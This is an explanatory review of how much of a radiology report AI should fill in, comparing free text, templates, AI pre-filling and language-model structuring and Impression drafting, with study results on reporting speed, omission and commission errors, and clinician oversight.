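# How much of a radiology report AI should fill in: effects on speed, errors and clinician control

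## How a radiology report is made and which steps can be automated

A radiology report is the document in which a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, records what an examination shows and what that means for the patient. The doctor who requested the examination often acts on the text without studying the images, so a mistake in the report can affect the patient even when the scan was perfect. Radiologists have long disagreed about how much of the text should follow a fixed form. In *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*, a statement from the European Society of Radiology, Pinto dos Santos, Kotter and colleagues (2023) trace the dispute to Preston Hickey, a Detroit radiologist of the 1920s. He noticed that nobody could analyse his colleagues' reports further because their language and style varied. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added the question of who writes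 the first version, because software can now enter findings in a form, or write the whole text, before the radiologist types anything.

### From image to signed report

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a radiology department into nine stages, from ordering an examination to following up the patient. Interpreting the images is stage seven and producing the report is stage eight. In practice, a radiologist does these two stages together, alternating between looking at the images and dictating.

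A chest radiograph (an X-ray image of the chest), for example, goes from the machine to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores the hospital's images. The radiologist opens it there, compares it with earlier images and dictates or types a report. A separate radiology information system keeps track of requests and reports. In *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues (2024) describe how their department in Mainz, Germany, added AI to this process. The PACS forwards each chest radiograph to a commercial AI product, which returns results about five minutes after the examination on average. A reporting platform uses the results to fill in a form, which the radiologist then corrects. The radiology information system releases the finished report to the hospital's main record system and to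 the PACS, where the requesting doctors can read it.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital workflow in which a junior doctor drafts the report and a senior doctor checks and signs it. The AI ran on a separate computer, and radiologists copied and pasted its text into their reporting system.

The parts of a report are fairly standard. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests a format that opens with the patient's details and clinical background. The Findings section follows and describes what the radiologist sees and does not see in the images. The last section, the Impression, is a short interpretation of the findings. It gives a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of candidate diagnoses where appropriate, and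 any further tests the radiologist suggests. A preliminary report may go out earlier if the patient needs immediate treatment. The report becomes final at sign-off, when a radiologist takes responsibility for it. The College wants the final report proofread and accepts an electronic signature.

### Free text, templates and two kinds of error

In a free-text report, the radiologist dictates or types in their own words, and much of radiology still works this way. Pinto dos Santos and colleagues informally asked contacts around the world and heard that German radiologists mainly dictate free text, although their national society offers 26 templates online. Most Swedish reports are free text too, even for rectal cancer, which has a dedicated template.

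A template is a prepared form with headings, fields or standard sentences. In a structured report, the radiologist fills in set fields, often from a list of choices. Researchers disagree on what separates the two. Nobel, Kok and Robben (2020), in *Redefining the structure of structured reporting in radiology*, quote three competing definitions, one of which would include any report based on a checklist, and argue that the term should apply only where a computer tool helps to build the report. Pinto dos Santos and colleagues use the term in its full sense only where software stores each item separately. By that standard, a drop-down list that saves "left effusion: mild" as its own piece of data produces a structured report, while a word-processor file with subheadings is only a template.

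Many templates also contain default text (words or values, usually normal ones) that stays in the report unless someone changes it. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested a chest template in which every field started at "none", or at "normal" for heart size. A radiologist who skips a field in such a template reports the finding as absent instead of leaving the field blank.

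A report can contain omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is a real finding missing from the report, including when a field wrongly reads "none". A commission error is a reported finding that is absent in the patient, or a real finding described wrongly, such as a mild effusion graded as severe.

In a hypothetical case, an intensive care patient has a bedside chest radiograph that shows a mild left pleural effusion (fluid between the left lung and the chest wall) and a small right apical pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall at the top of the right side). An AI product analyses the image first. It detects the effusion but misses the pneumothorax, and it reports a right-sided opacity (a whiter patch of lung, which could mean pneumonia) that is not there. If the radiologist signs the AI's version unchanged, the record will contain one true finding, one omission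 error (the missed pneumothorax) and one commission error (the false opacity). A correct report would put the pneumothorax first in its Impression, because the American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax among the findings that may need immediate or urgent action.

These mistakes are plausible. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* covers 114 pneumothoraces in patients who lay on their backs. The software found 97.4% of the large ones but only 44.9% of those measuring 35 mm or less. It did better in the upper lung zones than in the lower ones, which helps a little in the invented case. As for the phantom opacity, *Navigating the Spectrum* compares one AI product's output with the conclusions of radiologists who used the product. The AI alone reported pneumonia, lung nodules and fractures 2.4 to 3 times as often as the radiologists did. It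 also found substantially fewer effusions, so even its one success in the invented case is not guaranteed.

### Six decisions inside one report

"Writing the report" bundles together at least six decisions, and software can take over any of them without the others.

1. Which template to use. This limits everything after it. The template that Khoobi and colleagues tested had fields for heart size, congestion, effusion, opacities and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), but none for pneumothorax. A reader who saw the pneumothorax in the invented case would have had nowhere to put it. The version that the hospital uses for patients does have room for such findings.
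2. Which findings are present.
3. How severe each one is.
4. How to word them. "Possible small pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" may lead to different treatment.
5. What they mean together, which is the business of the Impression.
6. Whether to sign.

The main ways of working differ in who answers each of these questions first. In the table, whoever is named before an arrow answers first, and whoever is named after it can change the answer before sign-off. Where there is only one name, that person does both.

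| Way of working | Template | Presence | Severity | Wording | Meaning | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text report | None needed | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Template that the radiologist fills in | Radiologist | Default text, if any → radiologist | Radiologist, often from a list | Template's authors → radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
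| Software that arranges the radiologist's own findings | Software → radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist | Software → radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| AI pre-filling of a structured report | Department, in advance | AI → radiologist | AI or radiologist, depending on the product → radiologist | Template's authors → radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| AI draft report | AI → radiologist | AI → radiologist | AI → radiologist | AI → radiologist | AI, if the draft has an Impression → radiologist | Radiologist |

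Pre-filling means that the AI enters its own image findings in the template's fields before the radiologist reports. A draft report is full text that AI writes from the images for a radiologist to edit and sign. As the last column shows, the radiologist signs the report in every row, but they wrote the sentences themselves in the top row and may only have read them in the bottom row.

The default text in the second row involves no AI, but the people who wrote the template have answered "is there an effusion?" before anyone has looked at the image.

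### Levels of automation

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators worked on the question of how much to automate long before radiologists did. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued against asking how automated a whole system is, because its stages can be automated to different degrees. They separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In reporting, these correspond roughly to fetching the images, detecting abnormalities, deciding what the report will state, and entering and releasing the text.

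They gave a ten-level scale for automating the choice of an action, which MITRE, a US research organisation, reprints in a paper on aviation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers the full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, then always informs the person (7), informs them if they ask (8), informs them if it decides to (9), or ignores them (10).

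Plain dictation is level 1. A drop-down list from "none" to "severe" is level 2. The Mainz form is clearly level 5 for the presence of a finding, because the radiologist clicks to add each AI finding to the final report or to reject it.

Other pre-filled templates fit the scale less neatly. If the AI's value is already in the field and goes into the report unless the radiologist changes it, the report as a whole is still at level 5, because nothing becomes final without a signature. Each field is closer to level 6, because its value is accepted unless the radiologist vetoes it before sign-off. Default text works the same way. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or the absence of any output without enough checking, is probably a greater risk when agreeing takes no action.

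In the invented case, a form like the one in Mainz would require the radiologist to click to confirm or reject the false opacity. The AI missed the pneumothorax, so the radiologist would have to notice the air without a prompt and add it to the report.

One product can also operate at several levels of automation at once. In the pipeline that Jorg and colleagues built, software forwards the images without human involvement. The AI then proposes which findings are present, on which side, and with what probability (high, medium or low). The radiologist judges severity and can add that an effusion is slight, moderate or severe. The AI passes on only findings, so it contributes no Impression. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a system with nearly the reverse profile. Its language model uses no images. It takes finished radiologist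 reports, picks from 150 templates and fills in the fields, and it processed a hospital's complete archive without human oversight. That is close to level 10 for the choice of template and level 1 for every judgement about the patient. The model picked the best set of templates for only 74.4% of 914 sampled reports.

This is why a single score for a whole product is of little use to a buyer. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* proposes such a score, with six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. The levels may be useful for forecasting where the profession is heading, but neither of these two systems clearly fits any of them.

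Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, also criticize the finer scale. They agree with a colleague that models of this type may not describe what people do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real life. The levels are still useful for stating who acts first and who can object, but only experiments can show whether radiologists object when they should.

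### Reader studies and studies in live care

In a reader study, clinicians report a fixed set of cases under set conditions. Khoobi and colleagues had six resident radiologists and two medical students report the same 35 bedside radiographs three times, at least two weeks apart: once in free text, once in a template and once in a template pre-filled by AI. Because the images were the same each time, a difference between the methods cannot be due to one method having easier cases. Six experienced radiologists had already judged every image, so the researchers could count errors by comparing the reports with those judgments.

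This design is less realistic than clinical practice, because the readers could not zoom, dictate or look at earlier images, and no patient's treatment depended on their reports. The readers also all completed the sessions in the same order, with the AI session last, so some of the improvement could in principle come from practice. Jorg and colleagues avoided that problem by rotating three residents through different blocks of cases, so that no resident reported the same examination twice.

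Studies in live care follow radiologists through ordinary working days, with their interruptions, time pressure and many normal images. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,980 interpretations in which radiologists worked with AI drafts. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest radiographs over four months, with the AI's results visible for two months and hidden for the other two. One weakness of such studies is that the patients with and without AI are different people. Random assignment can deal with this, and the prospective study of the DeepSeek-powered system did assign its 20 radiologists at random. Another weakness, which random assignment doesn't fix, is that missed findings are much harder to count because no expert panel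 re-reads every image.

Reporting speed can differ greatly between experiments and daily practice. In the experiment by Khoobi and colleagues, trainees typing free-text reports on intensive-care patients took an average of 88 seconds per image. In the four-month study of daily practice, radiologists without AI took 14.8 seconds from opening an image to transcribing it. Pre-filling saved the trainees about a minute per image compared with free text, but the radiologists in daily practice could not save that much because they took less than a minute to begin with.

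## Templates that the radiologist chooses and fills in

In the least automated use of templates, the radiologist picks one from a list or calls it up by voice, then fills it in by dictating, typing or clicking while looking at the images. No software analyses the images, so any mistake comes from the radiologist, the speech recognition or the people who wrote the template.

### From stored sentences to menus

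The simplest template is a stored text block, often called a macro. *Contextual Structured Reporting in Radiology* describes one that radiologists in the Treant hospital group use to record that they have told another doctor about a critical finding. A voice command inserts the fixed text, the software adds the radiologist's name and the time, and the cursor moves to a gap where the radiologist dictates the other doctor's name. In the invented intensive care case, a radiologist who had phoned the ward about the pneumothorax could document the call by saying a few words.

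Larger templates cover a whole examination. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds at the University Hospital in Basel, Switzerland. One has a subheading for each organ, with default text describing normal findings underneath. The other is a checklist of features, for example for rectal cancer.

Templates with drop-down menus go further and build the sentences from the radiologist's choices. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Structured Reporting Web Tool* (Karim, Fegeler and colleagues, 2013) describes one made for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The radiologist selects the type of aneurysm and the reason for the scan, and the software shows only the fields relevant to those answers. A drawing marks where to take each measurement, and a graph plots the aneurysm's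 diameter against earlier scans. The last tab has room for free text.

### Shared libraries and why few departments use them

Writing good templates takes a lot of work, so radiology societies have tried to share them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) runs an online library called RadReport, and a joint panel with the European Society of Radiology has worked on its contents. But a template made for one company's reporting software may not work in another's. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that helps medical systems exchange information, therefore published a standard called Management of Radiology Report Templates (MRRT). Health Imaging's *Radiology Reports* describes it as a common technical format for templates with menus, tables and fields, including some that software can fill from other systems. For instance, the patient's age and sex could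 come from the hospital record.

IHE made MRRT a final part of its radiology framework in early 2022, but few software companies had adopted it. Pinto dos Santos and colleagues heard from their American contacts that the companies' lack of interest is the main reason RadReport's templates are not widely used. They think RadReport will very likely publish no new templates. RSNA and the American College of Radiology have turned to common data elements, which each define a single item of a report so that different templates can record it in the same way.

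Most templates in daily use are therefore local. Cincinnati Children's Hospital produced 228 templates within two years, enough for 94% of its 212,000 examinations, according to a summary published by Stanford Health Care. All 223 reports that the hospital audited at the end followed the standard format. Templates are harder to share across a whole country. The Turkish health ministry and radiology society tried from 2018 to agree on national templates but agreed only on report formats.

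### Does a template save time?

Bone-density scans suit templates well because the report is mostly a few numbers and their standard interpretation. Kim, Sobez and colleagues (2020), in *Structured reporting has the potential to reduce reporting times*, asked two residents (doctors training in radiology) and two final-year medical students to report the scans of 26 patients. Each reader wrote half the reports as free text and half with a point-and-click template, and nobody reported the same patient twice. With the template, the residents' median time per report fell from 4.96 to 2.71 minutes and the students' from 7.53 to 2.68 minutes. Both groups saved more time on follow-up scans, probably because the template calculated the change in bone density.

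The students and residents were about equally fast with the template, so the students saved more time only because they were slower at writing free text. They had to type it, since the hospital's dictation software was only for doctors, and they had never written a bone-density report before.

The four radiologists who tested the aneurysm tool also typed their free-text reports. Each reported the CT scans of 16 patients in free text and then, at least a week later, with the tool. Their average times were 35% to 44% shorter with the tool, but they had already seen each scan by then. Karim and colleagues did not test whether the content of the reports got better or worse.

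Results can conflict even for one type of image. *Structured Reporting Improves Radiography Workflow* reports that a template cut readers' average time per image from 88 seconds to 37 in the chest radiograph experiment by Khoobi and colleagues. Jorg and colleagues measured 85.8 seconds for free text and 85.6 for a template.

A radiologist who dictates fluently has less to gain from templates than one who types. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, lists an emergency radiology study in which templates shortened dictation but had a mixed effect on total reporting time. Dictation time excludes time spent looking, clicking and correcting, so it can fall while total reporting time stays the same.

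A template can save a typist's time without saving the doctor much. *Structured panendoscopy reports improve report completeness and documentation time*, a surgical paper from 2025, covers examinations of the throat and upper airway with a viewing tube. The surgeons took 259 seconds on average to dictate and correct a free-text report and 251 seconds to fill in a template, which is no real difference. The template was much faster only when the count included the 352 seconds that a typist spent on each dictation. A radiology department with speech recognition has already eliminated most of that typing, so a template would save it little of that time.

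Templates may help supervisors more than the person writing the report. In *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*, a study of leg artery scans, the total time to create a report did not differ significantly between templates and free text, but supervising radiologists spent less time on review and editing with templates. Health Imaging's *Structured reporting templates reduce turnaround times by as much as 35 minutes* covers 3,538 residents' reports from the Basel neuroradiology department. After the department switched to templates, preliminary reports were available 20.7 minutes sooner and final reports 35 minutes sooner. The 35 minutes includes waiting as well as work on the report, but the researchers attribute the gain to fewer corrections.

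### Accuracy and completeness

The clearest warning about templates comes from *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (Johnson, Chen and colleagues, 2009). Thirty-four residents dictated reports on 25 brain MRI examinations of patients with suspected stroke. Four months later they reported the same cases again, 16 by dictation and 18 by building their reports from standard phrases in drop-down menus. A neuroradiologist graded the reports out of 100.

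| Group | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round | Completeness, first round | Completeness, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation both times | 91.4 | 92.4 | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Dictation, then menus | 91.5 | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.3 |

The drop in completeness with menus is especially telling because the residents didn't have to find the abnormalities themselves. AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports* says that before writing each report, they watched a video in which a neuroradiologist read the scan and gave her interpretation. The menus also included every feature that counted towards the grade.

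One caveat is that Johnson made the videos and graded the reports, and she could probably tell which ones came from menus. But she had expected the menus to do better, according to Wake Forest University School of Medicine's press release *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009), so her expectations are unlikely to explain the result. According to the press release, the company behind the software had already closed. Residents who used the software complained that it was slow and too restrictive, so a better interface might have produced better reports, although only eight of the 18 answered the survey.

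More recent studies mostly favour templates. *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck* (2026) compared ultrasound reports on ten cases. Completeness averaged 72.4% with a template and 20.5% in free text, while accuracy averaged 77.3% with a template and 12.5% in free text. Free-text scores this low suggest that the graders were looking for many details that people rarely mention without a prompt, so the gap is weak evidence of how often free-text reports get the main diagnosis wrong. In the leg-artery study, two experienced supervisors also judged residents' structured reports more factually accurate.

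Every report in the bone-density study, structured or free-text, contained all eight items the researchers had chosen, so completeness could not improve. However, the two doctors who rated the reports gave the top quality rating to 64.6% of the structured ones, compared with 16.7% of the free-text ones. They found the two kinds equally useful for deciding what to do next with the patient.

The type of examination probably explains much of the disagreement. A bone-density template needs only a few scores, and its fields remind an inexperienced reader to enter each one. A stroke report has to give the location, age and size of the damage, any swelling and the state of the blood vessels. Finding the right phrase for each in a menu is laborious, so a busy resident may include fewer of these details. Familiarity with the reporting method also matters. Johnson's residents had years of practice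 in dictation and had trained on the menus within the previous two months, whereas the Munich students were new to both ways of reporting bone density.

### Errors that templates cause without AI

The most typical error with templates comes from default text. Suppose a template contains the sentence "No pneumothorax". The radiologist dictates "small right apical pneumothorax" in the Impression but forgets to delete the default sentence from the Findings. The report then contradicts itself, and the intensive care doctor can't tell from it which statement is true.

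In *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2014), two radiologists compared 644 reports from Cincinnati Children's Hospital with the audio recordings of the dictation. In 0.8% of the reports, a leftover template sentence contradicted what the radiologist had dictated, down from 3.9% in an earlier sample. The share of reports with missing words that changed the meaning of a phrase or sentence also fell, from 3.5% to 1.2%.

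This is good evidence for writing templates carefully, but it does not compare templates with free text alone. AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate* explains that the department already had standard templates when it produced the earlier sample. The new ones took 18 months to write and kept only the statements that a diagnosis requires, which presumably left fewer sentences to contradict. Nonsense errors rose from 0.05 to 0.4 per report. The earlier study had found that ready-made text on its own changed neither the error rate nor the dictation time.

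Checking the text against the audio also misses the more dangerous version of the error. If the radiologist overlooks the pneumothorax and says nothing about it, "No pneumothorax" stays in the report and nothing in the recording contradicts it, so the 0.8% count excludes these cases.

Some template text that a radiologist has left unchanged is obviously wrong to the patient. Isaac Francis of the University of Michigan, in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting* (2019), gives the example of a report containing the line "no gallstones" after a surgeon has removed the gallbladder. He worries that such sentences make patients lose confidence in a hospital. An error like this also shows that nobody checked the line against the images.

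The largest count of corrections comes from Basel, where Vosshenrich and colleagues tracked every word that senior radiologists added to or deleted from 78,625 residents' reports. In the Findings, seniors changed an average of 0.2 words per report in the two subspecialties that used templates and 2.0 in those that used prose. There was no such gap in the Impression, which everyone dictated in prose. This is consistent with templates reducing corrections, but the groups also differed in specialty: body and chest radiologists used templates, while the prose group was mainly brain, bone and breast specialists. The neuroradiologists corrected far more than anyone else, which may partly reflect their proofreading habits. Seniors might also read familiar default sentences less closely than a resident's own prose, so fewer corrections would not necessarily mean fewer errors.

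The most common corrections involved "left" and "right", which residents confused, and "one" and "none", which speech recognition confused because the German words *eine* and *keine* sound alike. Vosshenrich and colleagues found that these words made up roughly the same share of all corrections with and without templates. That is weaker than their conclusion that templates do not affect how often these errors occur. Seniors added "none" to the Findings in about 0.9 of every 100 body-imaging reports, which used templates, but in 4.5 of every 100 neuroradiology reports, which did not.

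A third kind of error arises when the template has no field for a finding. Most templates, including the aneurysm tool, have a free-text box for such findings, but the radiologist has to remember to use it. *Structured reporting of x-rays for atraumatic shoulder pain* describes a template that its designers kept narrow because covering every possible finding would have meant clicking through several levels of menus. The Cincinnati and Basel researchers checked only text and audio, so they could not count findings that went unreported because the template had no field for them.

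### Where the radiologist looks

Templates could also cause errors by drawing the radiologist's eyes away from the scan. An eye-tracking pilot published in 2023 tested this with three neuroradiologists and three senior residents, who each reported five brain MRI cases with templates and by free dictation. With templates, the average time spent looking at the images fell from 237 to 163 seconds for the neuroradiologists and from 224 to 182 seconds for the residents. Reports took longer to create overall with templates. The drop in viewing time only approached statistical significance, because there were six readers and individual times varied greatly. The pilot did not establish whether readers missed more findings when using templates.

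Khoobi and colleagues found the opposite, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*. Their readers gave more of their attention to the image when they used a template. Typing may again be the reason. A template forces radiologists to look away from the scan if they would otherwise view it while dictating. But those who type free text already have to look at the text, and a few clicks may let them return to the image sooner.

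### Why radiologists like or resist templates

*Perceptions of radiologists on structured reporting for cancer imaging* surveyed radiologists, 114 of whom used structured reports. Of these, 62% thought the reports were markedly better and 51% thought errors were slightly rarer, but 39% felt their workload had risen slightly. American hospitals also have a financial reason to use templates. They can bill for a "complete" abdominal ultrasound only if the report mentions the aorta and the inferior vena cava (the large vein beside it), and a template makes these hard to forget.

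The main professional objection to templates is that they lose nuance. Johnson gave an example in the Wake Forest press release, though she didn't intend it as a criticism. She explained that a radiologist who sees no bleeding on a head CT can say so in several ways, whereas a structured system might offer the phrase "No presence of acute stroke". Many strokes come from a blocked artery and involve no bleeding, so a radiologist who picked that phrase would be claiming more than they had seen.

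Personal style is harder to defend on clinical grounds, but it matters to the people who have to use the templates. *Structured and templated reporting* describes prose as part of the value an individual radiologist brings to the practice, and reports that older radiologists resist standard forms the most. One hospital's rollout plan, in slides from RSNA (2017), aimed to make the shared templates attractive enough that radiologists would prefer them to their own macros. That may be difficult with experienced staff. Of the four readers in the bone-density study, only the more experienced resident preferred free text. He enjoyed dictating more than clicking and entering numbers, and disliked having to open another program. The students preferred the template but warned that it could tempt people to click through without looking properly.

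## Software that arranges the radiologist's own findings

Some software turns ordinary dictation into a structured report, so a resident who would rather dictate bone-density reports than click through them may be able to keep dictating. The finished form may look the same as a pre-filled one, but the radiologist still supplies every finding, and the software arranges and words them.

The software can do three jobs, and a product may do only one of them.

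| Job | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a template | Examination code or dictated words | One or more templates | A template for the wrong body part or clinical question |
| Sorting dictation | Dictated text and a template | Filled fields | A statement left out or put in the wrong field |
| Writing the Impression | Findings text and the reason for the scan | A few lines of conclusion | A lost qualifier, poor ordering or too much detail |

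### Choosing the template

The simplest method is a lookup table. Each examination has a code in the radiology information system, and the software opens the template that the department has assigned to that code. This is enough for the invented intensive care patient, because a bedside chest radiograph almost always needs the chest radiograph template. It is less reliable for a chest CT, because the code identifies only the scan, and the best template may depend on whether the patient has a tumour, an injury or a blood clot in the lungs.

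Software can also choose a template based on the radiologist's words. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, the October 2026 study of a Munich hospital's archive, used an open-weight language model, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The model reads a report and selects the imaging technique, then the type of examination, then the template. Each selection narrows the options for the next, so the model never chooses among all 150 templates at once. It can also reject a report that has no findings or fits no template.

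The templates form a hierarchy. The 24 base templates, such as one for chest CT, contain the sections that all reports of that type share. Another 75 templates are derived from these and add or replace sections for a particular question, such as a mass in the chest. The remaining 51 stand alone. If the software picks the embolism template for a patient with a mass, the report still has the shared chest CT sections.

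The researchers therefore scored each template choice in two ways. It was optimal if it matched the expert's set exactly, and appropriate if every chosen template at least shared a base with the expert's choice. Of the 914 test reports, the model assigned a template to 95.1%, and its choice was optimal for 74.4% and appropriate for 82.3%.

These averages combine simple and complicated reports, and the software did much better on the simple ones. Its choice was optimal for 83.0% of reports on one body region but only 29.7% of reports on several. A scan for cancer throughout the chest and abdomen, for example, needs more than one template, and the choice is not optimal if any of them is wrong. Chest radiographs were much easier, with 209 of 215 correct.

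In the 234 reports without an optimal choice, the first error occurred at the imaging technique in 36, at the type of examination in 66 and at the final choice of template in 132. So the model usually identified the type of scan correctly and then picked the wrong template for it. Giving it the correct imaging technique in advance raised the share of optimal choices by only about two percentage points. Letting it reason for longer about reports on several regions made no significant difference. Each template is built around one main disease, so a patient with several diseases has no single correct template, a problem that a more capable model might not solve.

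The study used finished reports, so it did not test live reporting. The model could read every finding and conclusion before choosing a template. In live use, software that chooses before the radiologist speaks has only the examination code and the request. If it waits until the end, it has the radiologist's words, but the template comes too late to serve as a reminder of what to mention. Speed could also be a problem. The system took a median of 10.6 seconds per report when processing one at a time, about 70% of the time radiologists in the four-month study of daily practice took to read and transcribe a chest radiograph.

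### What a wrong template costs

Some of the model's wrong template choices would be obvious to anyone who looked at the form. It put 16 postoperative limb radiographs into pelvis templates and four chest radiographs into a lung ultrasound template.

Suppose the last mistake occurred in the intensive care patient's report. A lung ultrasound template might have no field for heart size, so the radiologist's statement about the heart would disappear or end up under an unrelated heading. A doctor who looked for it in the usual place would conclude that nobody had assessed the heart.

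Default text would make the mistake worse. A lung ultrasound template could come prefilled with "normal lung sliding", which refers to movement of the lung surface and is evidence against a pneumothorax. The report would then describe an examination the patient never had and contradict the pneumothorax the radiologist dictated. The Munich system avoids this risk by writing "not mentioned" in any field the report has no information about.

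The researchers argue that omissions are easier to handle than inventions because an empty field is visible, but this is true only if the template has a field for the missing statement. If the wrong template is used and it has no such field, the form contains no sign that the radiologist made the statement.

### Sorting dictation into fields

*Efficient structured reporting in radiology using an intelligent dialogue system* (Jorg, Kämpgen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier tool from Mainz, tried on CT scans for kidney stones, that fills in a template during dictation. The radiologist reports one organ at a time in ordinary speech, which speech recognition turns into text. The software then identifies the medical terms, the part of the body they refer to, and whether the radiologist affirmed, denied or only suspected each finding, and enters the results in the template.

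A set of 85 rules determines what else the template needs. If the radiologist mentions a stone but not its size, the software prompts for it on the screen. The rules also let the software infer some fields, such as recording the kidney as abnormal when the radiologist reports a stone in it. If the radiologist says "no pathologies", the software fills in all the fields for that organ and moves on. The developers wanted radiologists to keep their eyes on the scan, but reading the prompts still requires looking away.

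The tool did well on 82 invented phrases but less well on text from 50 real reports by 13 radiologists. On the real text, 96% of the values it entered were correct, but it entered only 83% of the values it should have. Many of the failures came from ordinary wording. For example, when there was only one stone, radiologists wrote "calculus" (the medical word for a stone), and the tool left the number blank because they hadn't written "one calculus". It also sometimes recorded details of the left kidney under the right. The test covered only right kidneys with stones, and it measured accuracy rather than time.

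The October 2026 study tested the same task on a much larger scale. Five residents compared the completed templates for 920 radiograph and CT reports with the original text, and edited 2,791 of 24,638 fields, or 11.3%. The rate was 16.3% for radiograph reports and 8.0% for CT reports. Each report had about 27 fields on average, so even a modest error rate left only 143 of the 920 reports that needed no edits.

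The residents corrected only reports whose template they had judged appropriate, so the 11.3% excludes errors caused by wrong templates. It also counts every correct "not mentioned" as a success, which is easier to get right than a complicated finding. But many of the edits were probably minor, because the corrected text stayed very close in meaning to the model's version.

The model omitted content much more often than it invented it. The residents found unsupported content in only 11 reports. A radiologist also examined the 100 reports with the largest differences between the model's version and the corrected one. The main error was incomplete copying in 63, a wrong or misplaced statement in 29, and invented content in four.

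*Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models* found that the accuracy of its models depended significantly on the individual physician's reporting style. A department should therefore test such software on reports from all its radiologists.

Weak evidence suggests that sorting software saves time. Young, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Hands-Free Approach With Voice to Text and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested it at Stony Brook University in New York. Four radiologists dictated their findings on 99 examinations, and researchers used GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, to put the text into the hospital's template. Four other radiologists reported the same examinations in the usual way. The median time was 25 seconds with GPT-4 and 32 seconds without it, according to Radiology Business' *Hands-free, generative AI system reduces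 radiologists' time spent creating reports*.

Seven seconds is a small gain, and differences between the two groups of radiologists could explain part of it. The gain could also disappear if the radiologist had to check the model's text carefully. GPT-4 had trouble putting findings in the right categories in complex cases, and it often added the phrase "correlate clinically", which gave the requesting doctor little information.

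*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Reporting*, a preprint about one radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, reports a much larger gain. The radiologist used a custom version of ChatGPT with templates for particular diseases. The time between one study and the next fell from 23 to 13 minutes for outpatient CT with contrast dye and from 18.5 to 7 minutes without it, but did not change significantly for MRI. These times include interruptions and breaks. The preprint compares early 2024 with the winter of 2025–26, so other changes over nearly two years could have contributed. The difference between CT and MRI is still plausible, because the preprint describes the CT studies as standardised and the MRI examinations as varied.

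Companies already sell tools that sort dictation in real time. HospiMedica's *Ambient AI Reporting Platform Streamlines Radiology Reporting* describes one that places findings in the right section as the radiologist speaks and lets the radiologist edit by voice.

People who read radiology reports seem to like having them structured this way. In *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports*, 66 radiologists, oncologists, technologists and medical students rated five free-text cancer CT reports and, at least four weeks later, versions that a language model had structured. The structured versions scored better on 11 of 12 questions, including how easy it was to find information. But everyone saw the free text first, so familiarity with the cases may have raised the structured versions' scores.

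### Writing the Impression

Software that writes the Impression uses only the Findings text, not the images, so it can't detect a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist dictated both a pneumothorax and an effusion, the software still has to put the more urgent finding first.

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, compared three Impressions for each of 200 CT scans at a Florida cancer centre. The original radiologist wrote the first. Rad AI's commercial model, which the company had trained on two to five years of each radiologist's reports, wrote the second. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model given detailed instructions but no such training, wrote the third. Both models received the Findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol. Ten doctors then rated the Impressions without knowing who or what had written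 them.

The Rad AI model nearly matched the radiologists. The original radiologists rated their own Impressions slightly more complete, at 2.87 out of 3 compared with 2.74, and found no significant difference in correctness. Independent radiologists had no clear preference between the two. Both groups strongly preferred either one to GPT-4.1, mainly because its Impressions were long-winded, averaging 75 words compared with 41 for the radiologists and 34 for Rad AI. The three oncologists, the only raters who receive such reports, had no significant preference. They found GPT-4.1 slightly clearer but no more useful.

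The safety results need more caution. Ratings of possible harm were low for every kind of Impression, and according to the paper, the radiologists' ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI text. But in its table, independent radiologists rated the possible extent of harm slightly higher for Rad AI than for the original Impressions (1.21 versus 1.12 on a three-point scale, p = 0.028). This small difference could easily be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Raters also barely agreed with each other on correctness, so the study is poor at detecting rare but serious errors.

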